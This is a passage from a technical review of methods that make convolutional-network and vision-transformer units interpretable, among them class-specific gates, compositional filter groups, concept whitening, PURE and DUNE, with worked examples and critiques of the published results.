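The tests also cover only photographs of animals, at most thirty classes and the top two convolutional layers, which keeps them within the limits that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge for the method. They also call the question of how to measure a filter's interpretability "an open problem". A replication could start by measuring part interpretability before the mask is applied, with and without the filter loss.

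## Tying filters to classes, image regions or named concepts

The filter loss of Zhang and colleagues ties each filter to a small area around a single peak, which suits a cat's head but not a patch of sky. Three methods published in 2020 and 2021 also change how a network trains, but tie filters to other targets. Class-specific gates tie a filter to a class, such as "cat". Compositional networks tie a group of filters to an image region of any shape. Concept whitening ties a channel to a concept labelled in example images.

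### Gates that open for one class

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, put a gate on every filter in the last convolutional layer. The gates form a matrix *G* with a row for each class, a column for each filter and values between 0 and 1. During gated training, the method looks up the row for the photograph's correct label and multiplies each feature map by that filter's value. Here is an invented matrix:

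```
         filter 1   filter 2   filter 3   filter 4
cat         1          1          0          0
car         0          0          1          0.4
truck       0          0          0          1
```

For a photograph of a car, the gates block filters 1 and 2, let filter 3 through unchanged and reduce filter 4 to 40%.

Ideally, each column would contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so that every filter served one class. Liang and colleagues relax this for two reasons. Several classes often share a high-level feature, and gradient training can't easily handle values that are either 0 or 1. They therefore allow values in between, but require the largest value in each column to be 1. They also penalise the sum of all the gates if it exceeds a limit *g*:

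$$\mathrm{loss}=\mathrm{CE}(y,\tilde y)+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}(y,\tilde y^{G})+\lambda_2\,\psi\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert G\rVert_1-g)\big)$$

CE is the usual classification loss, which compares the correct label *y* with the network's output. The first term uses the output without gates, and the second uses the output with gates. The last term is the sparsity penalty, where ψ can be the absolute value, for example. The gates in the matrix above add up to 4.4. With *g* = 5 there is no penalty, but with *g* = 4 the penalty would push the 0.4 towards zero, leaving filter 4 assigned only to trucks. It makes no sense to set *g* below the number of filters, because every column adds at least 1 to the total.

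Training alternates between passes with the gates and ordinary passes without them. The gates block most channels, so gated gradients are much weaker than ordinary ones, and adding the two together at every step would hinder the filters from specialising. On CIFAR-10, one in every three passes through the training images used the gates. In a gated pass, training adjusts both the gates and the network's weights, then divides each column of gates by its largest value and limits the results to the range from 0 to 1. In an ordinary pass, it adjusts only the weights. The finished network runs without gates, since choosing a row would require knowing the image's class. The method needs no labels other than the classes.

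Because the gates depend on the correct label, they also pass it to the final layer. Suppose a cat filter and a car filter both give 1 on every photograph. With gates, a cat photograph gives 1 and 0, and a car photograph gives 0 and 1, so the final layer can classify both correctly even though neither filter detects anything. Ordinary training, without gates, rules this out because both photographs then give 1 and 1, which the final layer can't tell apart. But a filter can still respond to other classes. If the cat filter gave 1 on cats and 0.5 on cars, and the car filter gave 0.5 on cats and 1 on cars, the network could classify both correctly with or without gates.

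### What the gates achieved

Liang and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Network and data | Ordinary | Trained with gates |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.69% | 91.92% |
| ResNet-152, six animals from PASCAL VOC | 84.47% | 85.18% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.76% | 67.84% |

They conclude that the gates do not reduce accuracy. That holds for the two small tasks, but on ImageNet the network lost 1.9 points, consistent with Leavitt and Morcos's finding that rewarding class selectivity lowers accuracy.

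The mutual information between a filter's average activation and a class measures how specific the filter is to that class. Averaging each filter's highest value over the layer gives the layer's score. On CIFAR-10, this score rose from 0.112 to 0.160. A filter that perfectly identified one of ten equally common classes would score 0.325, so the layer went from about a third of that value to about half, still far from each filter identifying a single class.

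The ImageNet scores, 0.551 without gates and 0.626 with them, cannot be on the same scale. When a class makes up one photograph in a thousand, a filter can share at most 0.008 of information with it, so the score must have been either calculated or defined differently for ImageNet.

Removing filters gave clearer evidence of specialisation. When Liang and colleagues removed the filters whose gates for "plane" were above 0.5, the CIFAR-10 network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network still recognised them after losing the 10% of its filters most active on planes. Gated training therefore seems to remove backup detectors as well as filters that respond to several classes, which makes the network easier to interpret but leaves each class dependent on a few filters.

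Filters trained with gates also located objects better. In the six-animal network, a single filter's activation map overlapped cats with an average IoU of 0.47, compared with 0.38 in the ordinary network. However, Liang and colleagues had cropped the photographs to individual animals and apparently measured the overlap on these crops. If a cat fills 60% of its crop, marking the whole crop would give an IoU of 0.6. The difference between the networks may be real, but neither score shows precise localisation.

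The gated network was harder to fool, unlike the networks trained with the part-based loss. Two kinds of attack that used only the network's predicted probabilities succeeded 14% and 15% of the time on an ordinary ResNet-20, while both succeeded 2% of the time on the gated one. All four rates are whole percentages, so the test may have used as few as 100 photographs.

### Knowing the class is not knowing the concept

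The standard example of a chaotic filter, one that responds to both a cat's head and a cat's legs, would count as clean under this method. Both parts belong to cats, so the gate does not separate them. Shen and colleagues therefore object that class-specific filters cannot represent finer patterns such as object parts.

The weights of the filters support this objection. In one experiment, Liang and colleagues fixed the gates in advance and compared the filters' weights by cosine similarity. Filters were highly correlated within a class and almost unrelated across classes. Liang and colleagues attribute the correlation within a class to its features occurring together. The filters for planes may thus detect much the same mixture of wings, fuselage and sky, and the label "plane" would not identify which part each filter detects.

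A layer of perfectly class-specific filters would add little to what an ordinary classifier already provides. The classifier has one output for each class, and the layer would give nearly the same information one step earlier, with a rough map of where in the image it came from. If the network classified a truck as a car, its "car" filters would be active, but they wouldn't show whether the wheels or the windscreen had activated them.

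In photographs that the network misclassified, the average activations resembled the gates of similar classes, such as cars and trucks or ships and planes. Liang and colleagues suggest that filters shared between classes cause these errors. But the average gate value in this CIFAR-10 network was 0.1000, the lowest possible with ten classes, so the classes shared practically no filters. A simpler explanation is that some trucks activate the filters for cars.

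### Groups that agree on a region

Shen and colleagues wanted filters that could represent regions as well as parts. They divide the filters of a high layer into *K* groups and compare the filters' maps with one another instead of with a template. For filters *i* and *j*, the similarity is

$$s_{ij}=\rho_{ij}+1$$

where ρ is the correlation between their feature maps across the training images. The similarity is 2 if the maps always rise and fall together, 1 if they are uncorrelated and 0 if they are exactly opposed. The loss is

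$$\mathrm{Loss}=-\left(\frac{W_1}{T_1}+\dots+\frac{W_K}{T_K}\right)$$

where $W_k$ adds up the similarities among the filters of group *k*, and $T_k$ adds up their similarities to every filter in the layer. For each group, the fraction measures how much of its filters' total similarity lies within the group.

Four filters might form two groups of two, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group and 0.2 between groups. Similarity is the correlation plus 1, so the similarities within one group, including each filter's similarity to itself, add up to 2 + 2 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 7.6. The four similarities to the other group add up to 4.8, so the within-group fraction of the total is 7.6/12.4, or 0.61. Raising the correlation within groups to 1 increases this fraction to 0.63, and lowering the correlation between groups to 0 instead increases it to 0.66. Training can therefore improve the loss by making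 a group's filters more alike or by making different groups respond in different places.

After each pass through the training images, the method keeps the weights fixed and regroups the filters with spectral clustering, which divides items so that the links between groups are weak. It then keeps the groups fixed and adjusts the weights.

The compositional network's loss has no peak, distance from a peak or mask, so it doesn't restrict filters to ball-shaped parts. A filter active across a wide sky would score badly under the part-based loss, but in a compositional network, a group of filters that are all active across the sky have matching activations. A filter that covered only the left half of the sky would correlate less well with the rest of its group, so the loss encourages each filter to cover the whole region.

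Filters in a group can agree without having one meaning. If they all respond to both heads and legs, their maps match, and the loss penalizes them only if other groups are active in the same places. The number of groups also limits how finely the network can divide an image. Shen and colleagues used five groups for each animal, so a group often has to cover several parts. On faces, 16 groups gave more detailed patterns than eight. Researchers have to choose this number before training, without knowing how many meaningful regions the images contain.

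For networks that distinguish several animals, a second loss makes groups of filters specific to classes. It computes the average activation of each group for every photograph, then makes these averages more similar within a class than across classes. Like the gates, it needs only class labels.

### What grouping cost and how Shen measured it

Shen and colleagues started each compositional network from an ordinary one that they had already trained. On VOC Part, the accuracies were:

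| Network | One animal, ordinary | One animal, grouped | Six animals, ordinary | Six animals, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 97.07% | 96.29% | 87.51% | 86.37% |
| ResNet-18 | 97.77% | 96.90% | not tested | not tested |
| ResNet-50 | 97.88% | 97.30% | not tested | not tested |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.29% | 97.52% | 91.28% | 91.75% |
| DenseNet-161 | 98.70% | 98.14% | 93.48% | 92.66% |

Grouping lowered these networks' accuracy by less than one point on single animals, while the part-based loss had lowered it more for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. VGG-16 dropped from 98.66% to 97.12%, but this comparison is less certain because the two figures may come from different designs. The figure for the ordinary network is identical to the one Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, while Shen and colleagues added batch normalisation to their VGG-16. On CelebA, results ranged from 0.6 points lower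 to 0.2 points higher.

Shen and colleagues scored each filter by calculating what share of its marked area fell on each labelled concept, such as the head, torso, legs or background. The entropy of these shares is the filter's inconsistency. A filter with half its area on the head and half on the legs scores 0.69, and one with 90% on the head and 10% on the background scores 0.33. Unlike the part interpretability score, this measure takes a filter's second part into account.

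A network could score well on consistency if all its filters marked the same small spot, so Shen and colleagues also measured diversity, the share of pixels marked by at least 20% of the filters. They compared networks at equal diversity. Compositional networks were more consistent than both ordinary networks and networks with the part-based loss. The filters of ordinary networks were hardly more consistent than a baseline made by shuffling feature maps between photographs.

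That last result seems to support Zhang's claim that ordinary feature maps are usually chaotic, but the 20% rule favours compositional networks. With five groups of equal size, one group contains 20% of the filters and can cover a pixel by itself. In an ordinary layer of 512 filters, more than 100 would have to mark the same pixel, although they aren't trained to. Reaching the same diversity may require lowering the threshold until each filter marks a large area. That area then spreads over several parts, even if the filter's strongest activations all lie on one.

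The pictures of compositional filters look tidy, showing whole heads, torsos and backgrounds. Shen and colleagues also show failures, which they call "very few", but give no count.

### Whitening two channels and then rotating them

With gates and groups, training determines what each filter detects. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) lets a person choose the concepts instead. It replaces one of the network's batch normalisation layers with a concept whitening layer, which removes the correlations between channels and then rotates the channels so that chosen axes line up with labelled concepts.

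For a list of activations *z* with mean μ, the whitening step calculates

$$\psi(z)=W(z-\mu),\qquad W^{T}W=\Sigma^{-1}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each channel varies and how far each pair of channels varies together. Afterwards every channel has a variance of 1 and no pair is correlated. Batch normalisation only equalises the variances.

Many matrices *W* satisfy this condition, because rotating whitened channels leaves them white. The second step uses this freedom. It looks for the rotation *Q* that gives the images of each concept the highest average activation on that concept's axis:

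$$\max_{Q}\;\sum_{j}\operatorname{mean}_{z\in c_j}\;q_j^{T}\psi(z)\qquad\text{with } Q^{T}Q=I$$

Here $q_j$ is the axis for concept $c_j$, and the condition keeps all axes at right angles.

The table follows four invented photographs through both steps. Each cell gives the values of two channels, and the mean is already zero.

| Photograph | Original | After whitening | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
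| Bed | 3.0, 1.8 | 1.4, 0.2 | 1.41, 0 |
| Airplane | 1.0, 2.6 | −0.2, 1.4 | 0, 1.41 |
| Street | −3.0, −1.8 | −1.4, −0.2 | −1.41, 0 |
| Forest | −1.0, −2.6 | 0.2, −1.4 | 0, −1.41 |

The original channels each have a variance of 5, and their correlation is 0.8. Both channels are active on the photographs of the bed and the airplane, whose directions are 38 degrees apart. Rotation alone cannot put the photographs on separate axes because it preserves the angle between them. Whitening replaces each channel with two thirds of itself minus one third of the other, which puts the two directions at a right angle. A rotation of about 8 degrees then places the bed on one axis and the airplane on the other.

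In a convolutional layer, the whitening step treats the activations at each position in each photograph as a separate list. For the rotation, Chen and colleagues reduce each feature map to one number by taking the highest activation in each small area and averaging these maxima. The classifier trains on ordinary photographs, and after every 20 batches the method uses the concept images to adjust the rotation.

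The concept images can come from a different dataset than the main photographs, which need no concept labels. Chen and colleagues cropped their concept images from MS COCO, a collection with labelled boxes around 80 kinds of object. If no dataset covered a concept, somebody would first have to collect and label examples.

### Accuracy and separation

The new layer had little effect on accuracy. Chen and colleagues started from networks already trained on Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 classes, and trained them for one more pass with the new layer. ResNet-18 lost the most, falling from 54.5% to 53.9%. VGG-16 fell from 53.6% to 53.3%, while ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 each gained 0.2 points. These figures are averages over five runs, each with three concepts. Using nine concepts instead of three lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by less than another half point.

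To test whether concept whitening separated concepts, Chen and colleagues divided the similarity between images of different concepts by the similarity between images of the same concept. In an ordinary ResNet-18, this ratio averaged 0.94, so images of different concepts were almost as similar as images of the same concept. Concept whitening lowered the ratio to 0.35.

Chen and colleagues also trained another ResNet-18 without whitening, using an extra loss that trained certain channels to classify the same concepts. The ratio was still 0.85, so the improvement did not come only from having labels. A channel can be trained to recognise a concept while images of different concepts still have similar activations across the layer.

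They also measured purity by the AUC, the probability that a random image of a concept activates its axis more than a random image of another concept does. In the 16th layer, the AUC was 0.993 for airplanes, 0.966 for people and 0.906 for beds. The axes generally scored higher than both the best single filter of an ordinary network and the directions other methods found by training a classifier on that network's activations.

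### What an axis carries besides its label

An axis with a high AUC can still have a second meaning. Suppose the test includes equally many images of all 80 concepts, and the "airplane" axis responds equally strongly to airplanes and cakes, and to nothing else. An airplane image would then always outrank images of the other 78 concepts and would outrank cake images half the time. The AUC would be 78.5/79, or 0.994, slightly higher than the real axis scored.

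In early layers, the label can also be wrong. When Chen and colleagues put the new layer near the start of ResNet-18, the images that most activated the "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds, and the "bed" axis responded to warm colours. Chen and colleagues regard these as simpler concepts that the network uses to approximate the named ones. That is a reasonable reading, but the label "airplane" alone would mislead readers about what the axis detects. When Chen and colleagues used the feature map's highest value instead of their usual average, the "bed" axis seemed to detect boundaries between colours.

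Concepts that occur together are also hard to separate. Whitening removes correlations between channels, not between concepts, so it makes two concepts perpendicular only in special cases like the example above. If airplanes and sky were still 60 degrees apart after whitening, the best pair of perpendicular axes would each be 15 degrees from its concept. An airplane with no sky behind it would then score 0.97 on the airplane axis and 0.26 on the sky axis. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that removing all correlation may be too strict for such concepts.

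Two channels can also have zero correlation and still share information. If one channel takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another is its square, their correlation is zero, but the first completely determines the second. Whitening can therefore leave information about a concept on other axes.

Most axes have no label, and the network may rely on those. Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 9,058 images of skin lesions to predict whether each was malignant. One layer had 512 axes, including one labelled for lesions of at least 10 mm and one for patients under 20. They measured each axis's importance by shuffling its values between images and checking how much the network's loss rose. Shuffling the age axis made almost no difference, and the size axis ranked above about three quarters of the others. The most important axis was unlabelled. Judging by the images that activated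 it most strongly, it seemed to detect the borders of lesions, which doctors also consider important.

The method was useful here because it pointed to a concept worth labelling next, but the labels explained little of the layer. The rotation step sets no target for the other 510 axes, and whitening mixes each original channel with the rest. Bau and colleagues found far fewer labelled concepts after rotating the channels of AlexNet, so the unlabelled axes could become harder to read than the filters they replace. Further training might restore some of the alignment, but the purity scores cover only the labelled axes.

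### Parts that several classes share

The same response can count as one meaning under one method and two under another. The last row uses the channel that Hesse and colleagues found in 2025, which responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers.

| What activates the unit | Class-specific gates | Compositional groups | Concept whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and legs of cats | One meaning | One, if the whole group agrees | One on a "cat" axis, two on a "head" axis |
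| Wheels of cars and trucks | Two, unless the classes share the filter | Discouraged by the second loss | One on a "wheel" axis |
| Sky behind birds | One, if the filter belongs to "bird" | One | Fits only a "sky" axis |
| Clocks and cauliflowers | Two | Discouraged by the second loss | Unrestricted on an unlabelled axis |

If filters are tied to classes, cars and trucks can't share a wheel detector, so the network needs two filters for the same thing. The part-based loss has the same drawback. Liang and colleagues let classes share filters to avoid this duplication, but their networks shared few. Across 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, each class typically had about six filters of its own, which left only four of the 64 for sharing.

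With 1,000 classes and 512 filters, some classes have to share a filter. The average gate value in the ImageNet network was 0.0016, so the gates summed to about 1.6 per filter and about 820 across the layer. At least 180 classes therefore had no fully open gate. The sparsity limit would have allowed about 100 classes per filter. Liang and colleagues attribute the much lower total to the rescaling step after each update, so the method can make filters more exclusive than the user specified. This may explain why accuracy fell on ImageNet but not on the smaller tasks, although Liang and colleagues did not test a looser version.

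Shen and colleagues expected the same problem and did not try more than six animals at once, because each class would then get very few filters. Three of their four six-animal networks lost 0.8 to 2.2 points of accuracy, but these networks used both the second loss and the grouping, so the results do not show which one was responsible.

Concept whitening assigns each axis to one concept rather than one class, so any number of classes can use a "wheel" axis. Each axis is at right angles to all the others. For concepts that often occur together, Chen and colleagues propose giving a general topic several channels that may correlate with one another but not with those of other topics. Airplanes and sky could then overlap within one topic, but a person would have to read its channels together, because each channel could have more than one meaning.

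## Splitting the mixed channels of a trained network

Filter losses, gates and concept whitening all produce a new network through training, so they cannot explain a network that is already in use. Other methods start from a trained network and try to separate the meanings of each channel without changing the network's outputs. Most of them assume that if a channel responds to two unrelated concepts, different channels in the layer below should activate it for each concept.

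In a hypothetical example, a channel computes a weighted sum of three channels from the layer below, with weights of 2, 1 and 3. A clock activates the first two inputs and a cauliflower activates the last two. Each activated input has the value 1.

| Photograph | Inputs | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 3 |
| Cauliflower | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 3 | 4 |

It is hard to tell from the totals of 3 and 4 which object is in the photograph, but the contributions clearly differ. Their cosine similarity is only 0.14 because the two lists overlap in a single small entry.

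The idea can fail in two ways. If a channel in the layer below already responds to both clocks and cauliflowers, both objects can activate the channel above through the same input. Their contributions then match, and the method misses the mixture. A method that looks only at inputs can also wrongly split a channel that has one meaning but can be activated through different inputs. For example, it could split InceptionV1's filters that each respond to dog heads facing left or right.

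### Separating meanings without changing the network

The early explanatory graph method recognises a part by its position relative to neighbouring parts instead of by contributions. Zhang and colleagues gave each filter several nodes, one for each candidate part, and linked every node to nodes for the layer above. Each link stores the typical displacement between two parts, so one can predict where a horse's ear should be from the position of its face.

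To place a node on a feature map, the method multiplies the activation at each position by how well that position fits the prediction. Suppose the map has a peak of 10 with a fit of 0.1 and a peak of 6 with a fit of 0.9. The scores are 1 and 5.4, so the method places the node at the weaker peak. It learns the links from the top layer down, without part labels. To do this, it alternates between matching nodes to activations and adjusting the displacements.

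Zhang and colleagues built such graphs for VGG-16, residual networks and part of a generative model. They report that the nodes helped locate object parts when only a few photographs had labels. The graph shows where a filter's patterns appear, but not which inputs made the filter respond, and it leaves out textures by design.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, turned to the layer below. For each filter, they took the 100 ImageNet photographs that activated it most and calculated how much each lower channel contributed:

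$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

Here $A_i$ is the activation of lower channel *i*, and the derivative measures how much the filter's activation $A_k$ would change if $A_i$ rose slightly. K-means clustering then sorts the 100 lists of contributions into a fixed number of groups, usually two, each of which stands for one "virtual" neuron. To interpret a new photograph, the method calculates its contributions and finds the group with the most similar average.

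This separated printed letters from orcas in filter 1381 of a ResNet-50's penultimate layer, and badgers from the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs in filter 915. Measured with CLIP, the groups were also more distinct than those from an earlier method by O'Mahony and colleagues, which clusters the activations of the filter's own layer. Those activations depend on everything in the photograph. For a filter that detects vegetation on the horizon, they vary with whether boats or airplanes are in view, although neither affects what the filter detects.

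K-means always returns the number of groups it is set to find. When set to two, it splits a filter that has only one meaning and cannot fully separate a filter that has three, as Dreyer and colleagues suspect happened with filter 141. The groups can also follow classes rather than concepts. For two filters, photographs of a single class had such similar contributions that the clustering separated that class from everything else.

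Dreyer and colleagues also used CLIP to look for mixed filters across the whole layer. They split each filter's image patches into two groups and compared the distances between the groups with the distances within them. The groups were clearly distinct for "a few hundred" of the 2,048 filters. If that means 300, it is 15% of the layer, about half the share Mu and Andreas found by inspecting a different network. But Dreyer and colleagues set no cut-off for how distinct the groups had to be, and three of the five filters they chose at random looked mixed.

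CLIP's groupings are biased too. Filter 271 seems to detect triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the windmills and the dogs in different groups, although the filter apparently responds to the same shape in each. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the aim should be to separate features that look different to people or features that the network processes differently.

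A virtual neuron only assigns photographs to groups. It has no weights or output of its own, so researchers cannot switch it off or directly search for an image that activates it.

### Replacing channel 1660 with three channels

Hesse and colleagues built the separated channels into the network itself. They first looked for channels relevant to more than one class, counting a channel as relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the layer's contribution to the class score in over 75% of the class's training photographs. Two dog breeds could share a relevant channel because they look alike, so the researchers then compared the average contributions from the layer below. This comparison gave the cosine similarity of 0.47 for digital clocks and cauliflowers in channel 1660.

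Hesse and colleagues chose the limit of 0.5 by hand, using WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. Almost all pairs of classes below the limit were also far apart in WordNet, so they are less likely to share a concept. They could still share one, because unrelated objects can have the same shape or texture.

To split the channel, the method decides which inputs belong to only one of the two classes. An input belongs to cauliflowers if

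$$\rho\cdot r_{\text{cauliflower}} > r_{\text{clock}}$$

where *r* is the input's average contribution for each class and ρ is a number from 0 to 1. With ρ = 0.5, an input that contributes 4 for cauliflowers and 1 for clocks belongs to cauliflowers, since 2 is greater than 1. An input that contributes 4 and 3 counts as shared. The same rule in reverse finds the clock inputs, and the method chooses ρ automatically to make the new channels respond as differently as possible.

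Three channels then replace the original. One drops the cauliflower inputs and one drops the clock inputs, but both keep the shared inputs, which would therefore count twice. The third, a residual channel, keeps only the shared inputs, and the network subtracts its output. For the invented channel, with the second input shared, the result is:

| Channel | Weights | Output for a clock | Output for a cauliflower |
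|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 4 |
| First new channel | 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Second new channel | 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Residual, subtracted | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

For a clock, 3 + 1 − 1 gives the original 3, and for a cauliflower, 1 + 4 − 1 gives the original 4, so later layers receive the same numbers as before.

The split of channel 1660 worked well on photographs that Hesse and colleagues had not used to make it. One new channel behaved much like the original on clocks and hardly responded to cauliflowers, while the other did the reverse. Synthetic images of the new channels also separated the two concepts more clearly. Faint cauliflower patterns remained in the image for the clock channel, perhaps because of the shared inputs.

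Hesse and colleagues then averaged the results over all the channels in the layer that met their criterion, but did not report how many did. The table shows each new channel's activation as a percentage of the original channel's.

| Photographs | First new channel | Second new channel | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First concept | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second concept | −21% | 125% | 0% |

The accompanying text swaps the two negative figures, but the table is probably correct. The two new channels minus the residual should equal 100% of the original. The table's figures give 105% and 104%, while the swapped figures give 93% and 116%. Rounding alone cannot explain the table's excess of 4 or 5 points.

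Inputs that suppress a channel may explain the values above 100% and below zero. For example, an input might lower the activation by 4 for clocks and by 1 for cauliflowers. With ρ = 0.5, the rule assigns it to the cauliflower channel, because −0.5 is greater than −4. Without this input, the clock channel responds more strongly to clocks than the original channel did, while the cauliflower channel still receives it and can become negative when the image shows a clock.

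The averages show that the new channels separate two classes, but not that each channel has one meaning. If the original channel also responded to a third object through the shared inputs, both new channels would respond to it. In the invented example, an object that activates only the second input gives 1 in all three new channels. The test would not reveal this, since it used only photographs of the two chosen classes. For the same reason, the residual could be near zero in the test but not for other classes.

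The method also needs class labels and treats each class as a single concept, so it would never flag a filter that responds to both cats' heads and cats' legs. Hesse and colleagues tested only pairs of concepts in the last convolutional layer, and they expect the method to work less well in earlier layers, where filters have less to do with classes.

### Dividing the weights without a residual

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, removed both the class labels and the residual channel. Hesse also worked on this method, which divides a unit into smaller units, called subunits, in four steps:

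1. Collect the positions in many photographs where the unit is most active.
2. List the contributions from the layer below at each position, and scale each list to length 1 so that only the proportions matter.
3. Group similar lists with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense groups, determines how many there are and leaves unclear cases out.
4. Create one subunit for each group and divide the original weights among them.

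DUNE counts each position separately, so it could in principle separate a cat's head from its legs even within one photograph. In the main test, Bağcı and colleagues sampled two positions from each ImageNet training photograph and used the 400,000 that activated a unit most, or about one in six of those sampled. This range extends well beyond the strongest responses, which partly answers Zhang's objection to explanations that cover only the highest activations.

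The division of weights depends on how strongly each input features in each group. In the invented channel, the clock contributions of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.89, 0.45 and 0 after scaling. The cauliflower contributions of 0, 1 and 3 become 0, 0.32 and 0.95. A group wins an input if its value is still larger than the other group's after multiplication by ρ. Clocks clearly win the first input and cauliflowers the third. For the second input, clocks win only if ρ is above 0.71. With ρ = 0.5 neither group wins, so the subunits share the weight equally:

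```
original unit          2    1    3
clock subunit          2    0.5  0
cauliflower subunit    0    0.5  3
```

For a clock, with inputs of 1, 1 and 0, the subunits give 2.5 and 0.5, which add up to the original 3. For a cauliflower, they give 0.5 and 3.5, which add up to 4. If there are more than two groups, DUNE can assign an input to several of them and divide its weight between those groups. It also divides the unit's constant offset, and the network adds up the subunits' outputs before applying any activation function.

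The sum is exact for any input, including objects that were not used in the clustering. But it would be just as exact if DUNE divided the weights at random, so unchanged accuracy shows only that the split does no damage. Other tests are needed to show whether the subunits are easier to understand.

### Results on DINOv2

Bağcı and colleagues ran their main test on DINOv2, which is a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network. They split each of the 768 units in one of its last layers into about eight subunits and compared the subunits with the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which only approximate the original layer.

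They measured coherence by taking the 100 photographs that most activated each unit and calculating how similar DINOv2's representations were at the most active positions. A score of 100 means the representations were identical. A second test chose one concept for each unit and used it to predict the unit's activation on new photographs. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual activations, and the network's accuracy when it uses each method's output.

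| Units | Coherence | Prediction from one concept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.2 | 0.10 | 84.3% |
| Random split | 35.7 | 0.13 | Unchanged by design |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 0.34 | 84.3% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 0.32 | 82.9% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 0.33 | 81.3% |

Matching Pursuit had the highest coherence of the SAEs, and Archetypal had the best prediction score. The random split shows that making more units does little by itself, and that the improvement comes from grouping the inputs.

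DUNE's lead over the Archetypal SAE in prediction is only about 0.01, and its score varied by as much between runs. Its subunits are much more predictable than the original units, but a correlation of 0.34 means that one concept explains only about 12% of the variation in a typical subunit's activation.

DUNE's lead in coherence depends partly on the clustering method. When Bağcı and colleagues replaced HDBSCAN with k-means, DUNE's coherence fell to 52.7, below the Matching Pursuit SAE, while its prediction score rose slightly to 0.36. A variant that clustered the activations of the layer itself reached a coherence of 80.1 but a prediction score of only 0.26. Bağcı and colleagues expected this high coherence, since the variant builds its units from the same representations that the coherence score uses. A measure based on CLIP avoids that problem. DUNE also scored highest on this measure,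 but by a smaller margin, with 68.0 compared with 65.5 for Matching Pursuit and 59.9 for the original units.

Three AI models that can read images also compared grids of photographs and picked the more coherent one. They picked DUNE's grid in 67% of its comparisons and Matching Pursuit's in 57%. Semi-NMF, an older method that describes activations as sums of learned patterns, was picked in 78%, but it lowered accuracy to 78.3%.

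How much an SAE lowers accuracy depends on its settings and on the network. Most SAEs in the comparison aimed for 20 active features at each position, and allowing more would normally bring the reconstruction closer to the original. One SAE kept an accuracy of 84.27%, but its coherence was only 22.6. In a vision transformer trained on labelled images, none of the SAEs lowered accuracy by more than about 0.2 points, so DUNE's exactness brought little practical benefit there.

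### The one convolutional test

The appendix includes one convolutional network, ConvNeXtV2-Base, where DUNE's advantage is much less clear. Bağcı and colleagues compared the original units, DUNE and four SAEs. These are the results for the original units, DUNE and the SAE with the highest coherence:

| Measure | Original | DUNE | Matching Pursuit SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 9.9 | 32.7 | 30.4 |
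| Prediction from one concept | 0.182 | 0.185 | 0.330 |
| Rank given by AI judges, out of six | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 86.74% | 86.74% | 86.69% |

DUNE had the highest coherence of the six, but its subunits were hardly more predictable from one concept than the original units. The Matching Pursuit SAE did far better on that measure and lost only 0.05 points of accuracy. The SAE looks like the better choice for naming what each unit of this network detects, although it reconstructed the layer only approximately.

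The two measures may disagree because coherence is measured only on the 100 photographs that activate a subunit most strongly, while prediction is measured on the whole test set. A subunit can therefore have a coherent set of top images and still respond weakly to many other things.

ConvNeXt also differs from the networks that prompted the complaint about chaotic maps, because rotating its channels does not make them harder to interpret. In a network where ReLU ties concepts to single filters, splitting the filters could help more or less than it does in ConvNeXt, and one test is not enough to tell which.

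### Negative, dense and redundant subunits

Subunits can take negative values, which makes their maps harder to read than those of filters after ReLU. They can also cancel each other out. Suppose a unit has weights of 2 and −2, and DUNE gives one weight to each of two subunits. If both inputs are 3, the subunits give 6 and −6, and the original unit gives 0. Both subunits then look strongly active at a position where the unit contributes nothing to the network's output.

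Most subunits are also active most of the time. An SAE might describe a position with 20 features, but an exact account with DUNE would need about 6,000 subunits, many of them with small values. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that these dense and partly negative values may limit interpretability.

A test on a small language model, Gemma 3 270M, suggests that weak activations are hard to interpret. An AI judge had to find the one passage out of five that did not activate a subunit. It succeeded 20.8% of the time, compared with 20.3% for the original units and 20% for guessing. When the other four passages all activated the subunit at more than 75% of its maximum, success rose to 38.3%.

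DUNE splits each unit separately, so several units that respond to dogs can each produce a dog subunit. Removing the duplicates would shorten the list, but the sum would no longer be exact. The number of subunits also depends on the number of positions and the minimum group size, so it is not a count of a unit's meanings. With 60,000 positions per unit, DUNE divided 673 of DINOv2's 768 units and produced about four subunits per unit on average. With 400,000 positions the average was eight, and with a smaller minimum group size it was 11.

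Despite these problems, the subunits give researchers finer control over a network. Bağcı and colleagues used LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, and tried to remove one object, such as a cake, from each description. They found the subunits that most supported answering "yes" when the model was asked whether the image contained a cake, then changed those subunits' values. The table compares the methods, each at its best setting, on 2,955 image-object pairs.

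| Units changed | Target object removed | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 41% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 53% | 60% |
| DUNE | 69% | 56% |

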